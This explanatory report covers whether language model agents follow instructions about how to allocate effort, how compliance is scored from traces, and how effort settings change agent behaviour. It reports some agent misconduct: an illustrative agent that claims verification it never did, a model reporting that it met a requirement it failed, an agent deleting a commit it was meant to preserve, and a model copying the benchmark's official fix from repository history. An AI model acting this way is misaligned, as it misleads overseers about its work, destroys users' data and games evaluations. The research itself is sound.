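# Do language model agents follow instructions about how to allocate their own effort?

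## What an instruction about effort asks for

A language model agent is a language model that works on a task over many turns by calling tools, such as a file reader or a command line, and reading the results. People who give agents tasks usually say what they want produced, and many also say how the agent should work, for example by telling it to read every file, stay within twenty steps, verify more, or put safety checks first. An effort instruction tells an agent how much effort to spend, or which activity to spend it on, but not what result to produce. Companies that sell models have built some of these instructions into their products as settings, and software developers write others into files that their coding agents load at the start of every session.

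### The agent loop and its record

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) uses OpenAI's coding agent Codex to explain how an agent runs. The software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call. An agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then, and its main product is often the code it changed along the way, which the final message briefly describes.

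Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for developers building agents on its Claude models, gives a small example. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file named auth.ts. The model runs the tests, and three fail. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source file, and runs the tests again. All three pass. The model tells the user so in one line, and the loop ends.

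A trace is the full record of one such run: messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and their results. Papers also call it a trajectory or a transcript. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. Traces don't always show the model's full reasoning. The record that Codex passes from one model call to the next contains a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted block, so a reader cannot see the reasoning itself. Tool calls appear in full, so they are stronger evidence of where an agent's effort went.

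### What effort is made of

An agent's effort on a task can be measured in tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), tool calls, steps or elapsed time. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) divides a coding agent's output tokens into thinking, tool calls and text addressed to the user. The model generates all three in the same way, and the customer pays the same rate for each.

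An agent's effort can be low on one of these measures and high on another. A command that runs a project's whole test suite takes a few tokens to write, but in opshin, a compiler project in Khatri (2026), *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, it takes more than 20 minutes to finish. An agent that combines several operations into one command makes fewer tool calls but may not do less work.

"Step" is the most ambiguous of these units, as the auth.ts example shows. Anthropic counts four turns in that run, three round trips between the model and its tools and then the final message, but its cap on turns counts only the three round trips. Codex would count one turn, because its turns run from the user's request to the agent's final message. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) counts each interaction with the environment as a step, which gives five if the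 agent reads each file separately. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) counts every model call and every tool call, which gives nine. These differences have caused errors. Khatri at first sorted tasks by number of turns and wrongly discarded eight demanding ones as trivial, because Codex had logged one turn per session despite making between 18 and 51 tool calls on each task. An instruction to stay within twenty steps therefore needs to define a step before anyone can judge whether the agent followed it.

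### Instructions about the result and about the process

An instruction can specify a result, such as "Fix the bug", or a process, such as "Reproduce the bug first", and an agent can satisfy either one while failing the other. Gritta and colleagues asked research agents how many points the drivers older than 28 had scored in a particular Formula 1 race, and drew up a checklist of the steps required for a sound answer. An agent running on GPT-4.1 gave the right total but added the points without using the code tool, which was a required step. One running on the smaller GPT-4.1-mini completed almost every required step but gave the wrong answer because it made a reasoning error when selecting the drivers.

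Instructions about effort are one type of instruction about process. Other process instructions, such as which tool to use to install packages, barely affect how much work the agent does. Effort instructions fall into four kinds.

An effort setting is a control that the provider offers, usually a scale from low to high. The user picks a rough amount of effort, and the agent decides how to divide it. OpenAI has a parameter that "guides the model on how much to think", with values that run from none to max depending on the model. Anthropic's *Effort*, documentation that covers its models up to Claude Fable 5.2 of November 2026, lists five levels from low to max. The level applies to all the tokens a model produces, including tool calls, and Anthropic describes it as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The harness sends the level with the prompt, and the model has learned in training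 how to act at each level. According to Hallie, the level influences how many files the agent reads, how much it verifies and how far it goes before it returns to the user.

A stated budget sets a numerical ceiling ("at most 20 steps") or floor ("at least three checks"). Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token ceiling for a whole run, which the company offered in beta on several models, the newest being Claude Fable 5. The model receives a running countdown of the tokens left but may still overshoot, because nothing enforces the ceiling. If the harness enforces a limit by stopping the run, the result doesn't show whether the model would have kept to that limit itself. For example, with a cap of two tool-using turns, the harness would have halted the auth.ts run before the model edited anything.

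A prescribed procedure names the steps and often their order, such as reproducing the bug, then fixing it, then running the tests. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) gives the example of an auditor who tells an assistant to open each file individually with the file-reading tool and to use no scripts. This kind of instruction fixes what the agent does, but the total number of steps depends on the task and can be large. The code repositories that Gloaguen and colleagues used to build their tests held 3,337 files on average, so an agent told to read every file, at one call per file, could not also stay within a limit of 20 steps.

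A priority among activities ranks one kind of work above another, as in "put safety checks first". It contains no number or list of steps, so it is the loosest of the four. "First" might mean done earliest in the run, given the largest share of it, or dropped last when effort runs short. An agent that scans a project for known vulnerabilities at the start and then runs no more safety checks has followed the first reading, but perhaps neither of the others.

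### Following as a caused change

An agent follows an effort instruction if the instruction changes how it works, in the requested direction. A trace that matches the instruction is not enough to show this. Suppose a user asks an agent to run the tests before finishing, and the trace shows that it did. If the agent runs the tests at the end of every job anyway, the instruction had no effect. The same problem arises with budgets. In Anthropic's worked illustration of a task budget, an agent with a ceiling of 100,000 tokens audits a repository and finishes after using 19,000. It stayed within the ceiling, but the run might have been exactly the same with a ceiling of a million.

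The comparison that settles the matter is between runs with the instruction and runs without it, on the same tasks, with the same model and harness. If the quantity of interest is the share of an agent's steps that go to verification, then the effect of the instruction is

average share with the instruction − average share without it.

An agent given the same task twice will often do it differently, so both terms have to be averages over repeated runs, and a single trace isn't enough to compare them.

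Gloaguen and colleagues ran an experiment of this form in early 2026. They gave four coding agents the same tasks with and without a context file, a document in a software project that gives agents standing guidance. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder. With a file present, all of them ran more tests, searched more and read more files. Files written by a language model raised costs by 20 percent on one set of tasks and 23 percent on the other, and neither these nor the developers' own files changed the success rate by a statistically significant amount. The file caused the change in behaviour, but it is less clear which sentence in the file was responsible, because the developers' files averaged 641 words and mixed descriptions of the code with instructions. Nobody had asked for some of the extra work. GPT-5.1 mini, for example, issued several commands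 to find the context file and then read it, sometimes more than once, although the harness had already placed its contents in the prompt.

The same researchers report that agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. This is weaker evidence that the mention caused the use if the projects that mention uv are also the ones built around it. The result also concerns the choice of a tool, and agents that reliably use a named tool may still be poor at moving effort from one activity to another.

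Khatri's experiment comes closer to a change in allocation. The opshin project's context file includes a warning that the full test suite is slow. Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the file, 2.44 times with the file in its prompt, and 1.67 times when it could look up the same text on demand. The agent ran narrower tests instead, and across the whole study context files made no measurable difference to correctness. Khatri says the evidence is thin, since the drop appeared on three of four tasks, came from a post hoc analysis, and could easily be chance (p = 0.25). The result is still interesting because the warning contained no instruction, so being told that the suite is slow may have been enough to shift the agent's effort.

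An instruction to write tests can require a large change from one model and none from another, depending on what each does without it. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that models with similar success at resolving software issues differ sharply in how often they write new test files without being told to. The experimenters asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner to write none. Even if an agent clearly wrote fewer new tests under the ban, that would not prove it verified less, since it could still run the project's existing tests.

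### One instruction, several responses

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to spend more of its steps on verification, meaning actions meant to test whether earlier work is correct, such as running a test or comparing the output with the specification. Without the instruction, the agent would fix a certain bug in 40 tool calls, six of them for verification. The table uses invented numbers to show what the agent might do with the instruction.

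| Response | Reading | Editing | Verification | Total | Verification share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction given | 14 | 20 | 6 | 40 | 15% |
| Shifts steps from other work | 11 | 17 | 12 | 40 | 30% |
| Works longer all round | 28 | 40 | 12 | 80 | 15% |
| Adds empty checks | 14 | 20 | 12, of which 6 empty | 46 | 26% |
| Ignores the instruction | 14 | 20 | 6 | 40 | 15% |
| Only says that it complied | 14 | 20 | 6 | 40 | 15% |

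Only the agent that shifts steps to verification has done what the user asked without lengthening the run. The agent that works longer on everything has doubled its checks, but it has also doubled the length of the run, so verification takes up the same share as before. That might satisfy an instruction to "verify more", but the user wrote "more of your steps", which asks for a larger share.

Empty checks are harder to catch, because an agent that added six useful checks and left the rest of its work alone would produce the same counts as the agent in the table. The two agents would differ only in what their checks could have revealed. Rerunning a test when nothing has changed since it last passed will seldom reveal anything. Print statements are a less clear case. The study of agent-written tests found that the test files contain more print statements than assertions. An assertion makes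 the test fail when a value is wrong, while a print statement just displays the value. Printing a value can still be verification if the agent reads the output and acts on it.

The last two rows have identical tool calls. They differ in the closing message, where one agent describes extra verification that it never did.

Someone who delegates work and reads only that message can't see most of these differences. A program that collects only the end result from Anthropic's kit receives the final text, the cost and the number of tokens. Those figures might show that one agent worked twice as long as another, but not whether a check it ran was useful.

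Judging an agent by its product rather than its process is sensible where a good test of the product exists. In its guidance on evaluating agents, Anthropic advises that it is often better to grade what the agent produced than to check for a fixed sequence of tool calls, which is too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. But a person who tells an agent to verify its work more often does not have such a test, and is relying on the agent's checks because nobody else is going to make any.

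## Measuring compliance from traces

A trace records what an agent did but not what each action was for. An agent that runs a script called check.py may be testing its fix, trying to reproduce the bug, or checking its Python version. To find out whether an instruction changed how an agent allocated its effort, a researcher therefore first labels each action by its purpose. The researcher then computes a score from the labels and compares scores on the same tasks with and without the instruction, repeating the runs to separate the instruction's effect from chance.

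### Labelling actions with rules

SWE-agent, a harness for coding agents, tells the model to follow a four-phase plan when it fixes a reported bug: navigate the code (N), reproduce the bug with a new test (R), patch the code (P) and validate the patch (V). Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, ran it on GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, and wrote a program that labels each action by fixed rules:

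- Inspecting files or folders is N.
- Writing or running a new test before any edit to the application code is R.
- Editing the application code is P.
- Writing or running a new test after that edit is V.

Other actions, such as checking dependencies, get a general label. When the agent types Python code straight into a command, the program parses it and checks for signs of a test, such as assertions or an import of a testing library.

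Under these rules, the label depends on timing as well as content. A script that exposes the bug counts as R when the agent first runs it and as V when it runs the script again after the patch. Only tests the agent wrote count as V. Running the project's existing tests gets a separate label, outside the standard plan, although most programmers would call it verification too.

Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand without seeing the program's labels. The two people and the program agreed with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The sample was probably easy to label. It consisted of the first action of each phase in 20 traces per model, and since 4 models × 20 traces × 4 phases is 320, every sampled trace must have contained all four phases. If the program's labels were used to pick these first actions, the sample could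 not have included a check that the program's rules had missed.

### Scoring compliance with a plan

Liu and colleagues compute three measures from the labels and combine them. Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan, m the number of phases, and L the set of labels that occur in the trace.

Phase coverage: PPC = |Φ ∩ L| / |Φ|

Order: POC = LIS(i₁, …, iₘ) / m

Fidelity: PPF = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ L|

Plan compliance: PC = (PPC · POC · PPF)^(1/3)

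PPC is the share of the planned phases that occur in the trace. For POC, i₁ is the position in the trace where the plan's first phase first occurs, i₂ is the position where its second phase first occurs, and so on. LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence of these positions, which is the largest number of phases that first occur in the right relative order. PPF falls below 1 when the agent adds phases that aren't in the plan. PC is the geometric mean of the three, so a high value on one can't fully compensate for a low value on another.

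Suppose an agent reads three files, edits the code and submits its patch. It has done two of the four phases, N and P, but not R or V, so PPC is 0.5. Those two are in the right order, so POC is 2/4, also 0.5. The agent did nothing outside the plan, so PPF is 1. PC is then (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63. The table applies the same formulas to other traces.

| What the agent did | PPC | POC | PPF | PC |
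|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, R, P, then one trivial test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| N, R, P, then ten good tests | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R, N, P, V | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| N, P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| N, P, then the project's existing tests | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| N only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 |

The third row comes from the study. The agent began reproducing the bug at step 1 and navigating at step 5, then patched at step 8 and validated at step 10. In plan order, the positions are 5, 1, 8 and 10, and the longest increasing run (1, 8, 10) has length 3.

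Skipping a phase lowers the score twice, because it reduces both coverage and order. At the bottom of the scale, an agent that reads some code and gives up still scores 0.40, so a PC of 0.6 is worse than it looks. Because the rules define R as coming before the patch and V as coming after it, an agent that covers all four phases has at least three of them in order. The oddest result is in the fifth row, where an agent that patches the code and then runs the project's own test suite scores lower than one that patches the code and checks nothing.

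The top two rows matter most for the question of effort. All three measures depend only on whether a phase occurs and where it first occurs, so one test that asserts 1 equals 1 scores the same as ten tests that check the difficult cases. PC can show that an agent went through a procedure, but an instruction to validate more thoroughly could work perfectly without changing PC.

A checklist can cover finer requirements. In their position paper, Gritta and colleagues propose that experts write yes/no questions about the steps each task requires. A language model reads the whole trace and answers them, and the score is the share of yes answers. Experts can give important steps extra weight. The question about Formula 1 drivers had twelve checklist items. The GPT-4.1 agent missed only the one about the code tool, so it scored 11/12, or 92 out of 100. With weights it scored 84, so that item must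 have carried about 16 percent of the total. GPT-4.1-mini, which got the answer wrong, scored 97. The weights are a judgement about risk, and the researchers say that no single weighting suits every application.

Some instructions apply only under a condition, such as "if you change the database, run the migration tests". An agent that never changed the database has neither followed nor broken this instruction. In *Skill Coverage* (2026), which measures how thoroughly a set of test runs exercises an agent's written instructions, the labeller first checks whether the condition arose in the trace, and only then whether the agent did what the instruction requires. Otherwise, an agent can look obedient or negligent just because the condition seldom arose in its tasks.

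### Counts and shares

Measuring compliance with an instruction to "verify more" requires both the number of verification steps and their share of all steps. Suppose an agent takes 4 verification steps in a run of 40 without the instruction. If it takes 6 in a run of 60 with the instruction, it has done more work but hasn't reallocated its effort, because the share is still 10 percent. If it takes 9 in a run of 60, the share rises to 15 percent, so the agent has both worked more and moved effort towards checking. The share alone can also mislead, since 4 verification steps in a run of 20 would raise it to 20 percent only because the agent did less other work.

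In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared runs of eight models at different effort settings. They measured verification both as a count and as a share of the labelled passages in each trace. Both measures were necessary because the runs differed so much in length. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6-sol made nearly twice as many model calls at the extra-high level as at low on tasks that it solved at every level, so its count of checks could have nearly doubled even if the share stayed the same.

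The share of effort that goes to verification also depends on the unit of measurement. A slow test suite counts the same as a quick syntax check when effort is measured in steps, and counts for almost nothing when it is measured in tokens. A share of labelled passages, as in Sun and colleagues, partly reflects how much an agent writes about its checks. None of these measures is wrong, but an instruction could raise the share on one and lower it on another, so a claim that an agent "spent more on verification" should name the unit.

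### Scores for budgets

Scoring compliance with a ceiling on steps or tokens requires knowing only how much the agent spent, so no one has to label what the spending was for. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) define two measures in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. Let b be the stated budget, C the amount the run spent, and R equal to 1 if the run solved the task and 0 otherwise.

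Within-budget success: U(b) = E[R · 1(C ≤ b)]

Natural compliance: Comp(b) = P(C ≤ b)

1(C ≤ b) equals 1 when the run stays within budget and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over tasks and runs. Within-budget success is the share of runs that solve the task without exceeding the budget. Natural compliance is the share that end within budget, solved or not, when nothing outside the agent cuts them off. C can be the number of steps (one per turn), tokens (including thinking tokens), or API calls (the researchers count only those that ran).

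In a hypothetical set of ten runs with a ceiling of 20 steps, five solve the task within 20 steps, two solve it in 25, two give up early, and one fails after 30. Overall success and natural compliance are both 70 percent, but within-budget success is 50 percent. An agent that stopped at once every time would have perfect natural compliance and no successes. Lamb and colleagues also measure the size of an overrun, as the average of C/b − 1 over the runs that exceed the budget. The two 25-step runs are 25 percent over and the 30-step run is 50 percent over, so the average is 33 percent.

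High compliance may mean only that the budget was loose. To test this, researchers can vary b while keeping the tasks the same and see whether spending changes with it, as Lamb and colleagues do when they plot spending against the stated budget. For a floor, the inequality is reversed, so the agent complies by spending at least the stated amount. If the floor is on a type of activity ("at least three checks"), labelling is again a problem, because someone has to decide what counts as a check.

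### Comparing runs and repeating them

The effect of an instruction is best measured by taking the difference between the average scores with and without it on each task, then averaging those differences over all tasks. This matters because tasks differ far more than instructions do. A bug in a payment system may call for twenty checks and a spelling mistake for none, so if one group had a few more hard tasks, the resulting difference in scores could look like an effect of the instruction.

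When Liu and colleagues deleted the plan from the prompt, the agents still went through much of the standard procedure, so a high PC under the plan is weak evidence that the plan produced it. Sun and colleagues kept the tasks, prompts and harness fixed and changed only the effort setting. They had labels at both the lowest and highest settings for 468 pairs of model and task. To estimate how much the average differences might depend on the choice of tasks, they used a bootstrap, resampling the tasks with replacement 10,000 times and recalculating the difference each time. They marked a change if the interval containing the middle 90 percent of the results excluded zero. They tested ten groups of behaviour without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so about one group would be marked by chance even if the setting had no effect.

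An agent's results also vary by chance from run to run. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times on 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. Although the prompt stayed the same, the outcome differed between runs on 96 to 210 of the tasks, depending on the model. This noise can easily be mistaken for an effect of the plan. In their initial comparison, the researchers found 96 cases across the four models in which an agent solved a task without the plan but failed it with the plan. When they kept only tasks whose outcome under the plan was the same in all three runs, 31 cases remained.

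Even those 31 are uncertain, because each success without the plan appears to come from a single run. The study's total of 21,120 traces equals one run per task and model for each of its eight settings, plus two extra runs of the standard plan. Discarding the unstable tasks also removes tasks that the agent can only just solve, where an instruction is most likely to make a difference.

Sun and colleagues ran each agent task once per effort level because of the cost. They found tasks that a model solved at a lower level and failed at a higher one. They then checked for such reversals with four runs per task on another benchmark. The reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance. One run per setting can support an average over many tasks, but it can't show that extra effort made an agent fail a particular task.

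### Labels from language models

Labelling rules take little compute and give repeatable results, but someone has to write them for each kind of work. They suit coding because editing a file and running a test look different in a tool log. For other material, researchers often label with a language model.

*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents the most general scheme, Act-ONOMY, which was built from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in research papers. It has ten top-level actions: grounding (exchanging information with users, tools or the environment), retrieval, reasoning, planning, evaluating, deciding, executing, reflecting, learning and memory. These are divided into 46 subactions and 120 narrower categories. A model reads the trace turn by turn, picks out passages in the agent's thoughts and actions that indicate some behaviour, and labels each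 at all three levels. If a passage is ambiguous, the model can consult a library of cases that people have already decided.

The "evaluating" label covers most verification, but it also covers other behaviour. In one trace from Gao and colleagues, SWE-agent was fixing a bug in the web framework Django. It wrote that it "would be prudent to test" its changes, then that it couldn't run a Django server, and then submitted the patch untested. The labelling model tagged both remarks as evaluating, which raised the share of evaluating in that trace even though the agent had skipped the check. Sun and colleagues, who used Act-ONOMY with Claude Sonnet 5 as the labeller, counted three narrower categories as verification: planning a verification step, running a verification command, and confirming that an actual result matches the expected one. These categories are closer to what a user wants to measure,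 but the planning category still includes checks that the agent may never have made.

Other researchers use a model to judge the run. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a separate judge for each of several questions about an agent's goal, plan and actions. The plan adherence judge scores how closely the actions match the plan, and the execution efficiency judge checks for redundant steps and wasted resources. Both bear on effort, but the plan is one the agent stated itself, not one prescribed by a user. The researchers leave out the plan judges when the agent does not write its plan into the trace.

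An intermediate method gives the model a short list of purposes to choose from. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) did this for actions in two coding benchmarks and compared the results with labels from three people. The table compares this method's reliability with that of the others. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) used the open model GPT-OSS-120B to apply Act-ONOMY to 947,383 steps from real traces, and compared a small sample of the model's labels with one person's.

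| Labels | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for four plan phases (Liu and colleagues) | Two people, 320 actions | kappa 0.99 |
| Model with a short list of purposes and failure stages (*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*) | Three people | 94%, kappa 0.93 |
| Model answering a checklist (Gritta and colleagues, GPT-4.1 as judge) | Human answers, 20 tasks | 96% on public tasks, 98% on new ones |
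| Model using Act-ONOMY's ten actions on sentences from papers (Gao and colleagues) | One person | kappa 0.74 |
| Model using Act-ONOMY's ten actions on traces (Zhao and colleagues) | One person, 56 steps | kappa 0.30 |
| Model judging plan adherence (Jia and colleagues) | Human scores, 59 traces | 86% |
| Model judging execution efficiency (Jia and colleagues) | Human scores, 59 traces | 36% |

Agreement is high when the labeller chooses from a few concrete purposes or answers a factual question, and it drops when the categories are abstract. It also depends on the kind of task and the model doing the labelling. In the harness study, kappa for action labels was at least 0.88 on SWE-Bench, where most runs follow a similar course, but went as low as 0.76 on Terminal-Bench, whose command-line tasks vary more. On the newly written checklist tasks, o3-mini agreed with people on only 74 percent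 of the answers.

The two Act-ONOMY rows show that agreement on one kind of text is a poor guide to agreement on another. Two people using the scheme on sentences from papers reached a kappa of 0.87, so people can apply the categories consistently to tidy descriptions, but traces are messier. Zhao and colleagues compared a person's labels with a model's on 56 trace steps. For evaluating, the category that matters most here, they report a kappa of −0.16, which is worse than chance. The person found it in 7 steps and the model in 9, and with those counts, a kappa of −0.16 means that they never chose the same step. They would still have agreed on 71 percent of the steps because both left most of them unmarked, so a percentage alone can be misleading for a rare activity such as verification. The sample is tiny and the labeller was not a leading model, so the figure doesn't discredit every use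 of Act-ONOMY. Gao and colleagues consider the scheme good enough for comparing broad profiles, but say that finer interpretation needs more validation.

Jia and colleagues ran each judge five times on the same traces. The execution efficiency judge was the most consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure of agreement) of 0.93, but it agreed least with human scores. The researchers suspect that it marked runs down for errors unrelated to efficiency. It did better on a company's data-analysis agent, where it matched people on 88 percent of 17 traces. The plan adherence judge caught 89 percent of the errors that people had annotated, but only 52 percent of what it flagged was in the annotations. The researchers say some of the rest were real errors that the annotators had missed, so its true precision is probably higher.

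Two models may agree because they share mistakes, as may repeated runs of one model. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Annotrace*, a tool for labelling traces step by step, report that two models agreed 91 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. People do not always agree either, and in *CodeTracer* (2026), human annotators reached a kappa of 0.73 on which step had been critical to an error. *Failure as a Process* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 draft the labels and two people correct them, and reports kappas between 0.78 and 0.94. Starting from the same draft may have raised the two people's agreement.

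Labelling errors distort a comparison less when they are equally common in both groups of runs. In that case, they tend to make a real difference look smaller. An instruction to verify can make errors more common in one group, because it may change how the agent writes. If an agent told to verify more starts writing "let me double-check" before ordinary actions, a labelling model that reads this text could count those actions as verification. Rules based only on tool calls are less prone to this error.

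### What a trace leaves out

Much of an agent's reasoning may be missing from its trace. If an agent rechecks a calculation in reasoning that the provider hides, the trace will contain no verification step, whereas it would if the agent ran a command to do the same check. An instruction or setting that shifts work from hidden reasoning into tool calls can therefore look like an increase in checking. This is a real risk, since some agents in the experiments by Sun and colleagues made up for disabled reasoning with longer runs. Token counts can show how much hidden reasoning took place, but not what it was for.

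A label is also weak evidence of whether a check was any good. In one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the benchmark's test showed that it did not. The low-effort run passed. In another task, GLM-5.2's maximum-effort run contained more verification than its lower-effort run, but the agent rewrote the repository's history and removed a commit it was supposed to preserve. Sun and colleagues could see these failures because the benchmark had an independent test. A researcher could evaluate the agent's own tests by running them against a deliberately broken version of the code to see whether they fail, but that requires a new experiment.

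A trace also doesn't show why an agent skipped a step. When Liu and colleagues removed reproduction from the plan, DeepSeek-R1's compliance with the remaining phases was low. In 349 runs it had written its tool calls in the wrong format, which led to repeated errors and ended the runs early. The formula treats this the same as a decision to ignore the plan. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy bugs but reproduced hard bugs more often, which looks like sensible judgement but could also be a habit learned in training. The researchers also suspected that a plan loses influence as a long run fills the context with other text, so they repeated the plan every five steps and compared the new runs with the old.

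## Effort settings and instructions about reasoning

Effort settings are the easiest effort instructions to test, because a researcher can change one parameter and leave the task, prompt and harness unchanged. Experiments from 2026 show that a higher setting reliably makes agents do more work, but also changes how they divide that work in ways nobody asked for. In tests from 2025, open models followed written instructions about reasoning much less reliably.

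### What a user changes by choosing a level

Anthropic describes its effort levels by how the model behaves. At lower levels, Claude models tend to combine several operations into one tool call, make fewer calls, start work without a preamble and confirm the result briefly. At higher levels, they may make more calls, explain their plan first, summarise their changes in detail and write more code comments. OpenAI describes its levels mainly by the work they suit. It suggests low for drafting and customer support, medium for agentic coding and research, high for complex debugging, xhigh (extra high) for long runs such as security reviews, and max for the most complex tasks. Neither company's page gives a number of tokens, tool calls or checks for any level.

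The same effort level can produce different amounts of work on different models. Anthropic warns that the levels on Claude Sonnet 5.5 don't produce the same amount of thinking as those on Claude Sonnet 5, and advises developers to test the levels again when they change models. Requests that don't set a level use the model's default, which is high for most Claude models but medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. A developer who moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without setting the level therefore goes from high to medium.

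It is also not obvious which parts of the work an effort level affects. Anthropic's levels apply to all tokens, but in its notes on Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic says that effort barely changes the length of replies and tells developers to ask for shorter replies in the prompt. Anthropic also warns that with long agent prompts, low effort makes Haiku 5.5 more likely to skip a search, skip a check or stop early. A user who chooses low effort to save money may not expect the model to skip checks.

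An effort level doesn't let the user specify which activity should get the effort. The nearest substitute is to change the level during a conversation, which several recent Claude models allow. For example, a user could have the agent write code at medium and then review it at xhigh.

### How much more work agents do

In October 2026, Sun and colleagues published the most thorough experiment on effort settings. They tested four proprietary models (GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-5.6-terra, GPT-5.6-luna and Claude Sonnet 5) and four with open weights (GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash). OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Two of the four benchmarks, AIME 2026 (30 competition mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), need only a single answer. The other two require an agent. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks, and the researchers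 used 44 problems from SWE-Bench Pro, which draws its software problems from real code repositories.

Models usually solve more tasks at higher effort, and hard tasks take longer, so comparing average costs directly would mix two effects. The researchers therefore compared costs only on tasks that a model solved at every effort level. On these tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol averaged 14.7 model calls at low and 28.4 at xhigh, while the cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Cost grew faster than the number of calls because the model reasoned more in each call and because every call processes the whole record of the run so far. Charges for that input rose from $0.17 to $0.60.

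On Terminal-Bench, raising the effort setting from low to xhigh multiplied the cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6-sol and by 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. The largest increase in the study was 42-fold. The models had already solved all of these tasks at low effort, so the extra spending didn't raise their scores, though it might have improved qualities the benchmark doesn't test, such as code readability.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the effort setting works more like a fixed multiplier than like an upper limit that the model adapts to the task. This can be true even if, as OpenAI states, its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks. A model may use fewer tokens on an easy task than on a hard one at the same effort level, and still use far more on the easy task at xhigh than at low.

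Each agent task ran only once per effort level, but the researchers also analysed repeated runs from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software tasks, and the finding about total work held up there. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the average cost rose with each increase in effort level for all five models they examined. From low to xhigh, it rose 4.2-fold for GPT-5.6-sol and 5.2-fold for Claude Sonnet 5.

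On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh. At xhigh it failed eight tasks it had solved at high, and solved five it had failed. Such losses can result from chance or from the benchmarks' rules. Terminal-Bench ends a run when its time limit expires, and SWE-Bench Pro counts a correct solution as a failure if it cost more than $5. At higher effort, agents may therefore have solved some of the lost tasks too slowly or at too high a cost to get credit.

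Because a fixed effort level uses more effort than easy tasks need, the researchers let each model choose its own level. They showed it the task description and told it to pick the lowest level at which it believed it would succeed. On the whole, the models' choices did no better than random ones. A better method was to start at the lowest level and retry at the highest only if the result failed an outside check. Compared with always using xhigh, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0 to 88.6 percent and cut costs by 17 percent.

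That comparison favours the retry method, which gets a second attempt at the tasks it fails first time. With the DeepSWE runs, the researchers could give every method a second attempt. GPT-5.6-sol then solved 59.6 percent of tasks with two tries at low, at an average cost of $1.69. It solved 76.8 percent with low followed by xhigh, at $3.80, and 79.9 percent with two tries at xhigh, at $6.04. Retrying at a higher level therefore saves money but doesn't make the agent more capable. It also requires a trustworthy test of the result, which many users don't have.

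### Where the extra work goes

The effort setting changed both how much work the agents did and how they divided it among different kinds of behaviour. In the traces that Sun and colleagues labelled, from 30 tasks in each agent benchmark, the share of text devoted to evaluating changed more than the share for any other group of behaviour.

The number of verification labels also rose with effort level. On SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models had more at the higher level, both on tasks they passed at both levels and on tasks they failed at both. Labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain a rise in all eight models. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5's average rose from 6.6 to 12.3 per run on tasks it passed at both levels, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both.

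The researchers point out that the extra checking need not change the result. Their comparison can't show whether it ever does, because it includes only tasks with the same outcome at both effort levels, which leaves out any that an agent fails at low effort and passes at high effort. An agent that is getting a task wrong would benefit most from more checks, yet Claude Sonnet 5 added only about one per run on tasks it failed and almost six on tasks it passed.

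GPT-5.6-sol also read the official fix for a bug much more often at higher effort. The software environments in SWE-Bench Pro contained each project's full history, which could include that fix. The model read it on 15.9 percent of tasks (7 of 44) at low effort and 75.0 percent (33 of 44) at xhigh. In one task, from the openlibrary project, the agent wrote its own fix, then searched the history, found the official one, overwrote its own file with it and confirmed that the two matched before submitting. With reasoning off, the same model had solved the task from the bug report and the code, in 15 calls instead of 27 and at about a fifth of the cost, and the benchmark scored both runs as successes.

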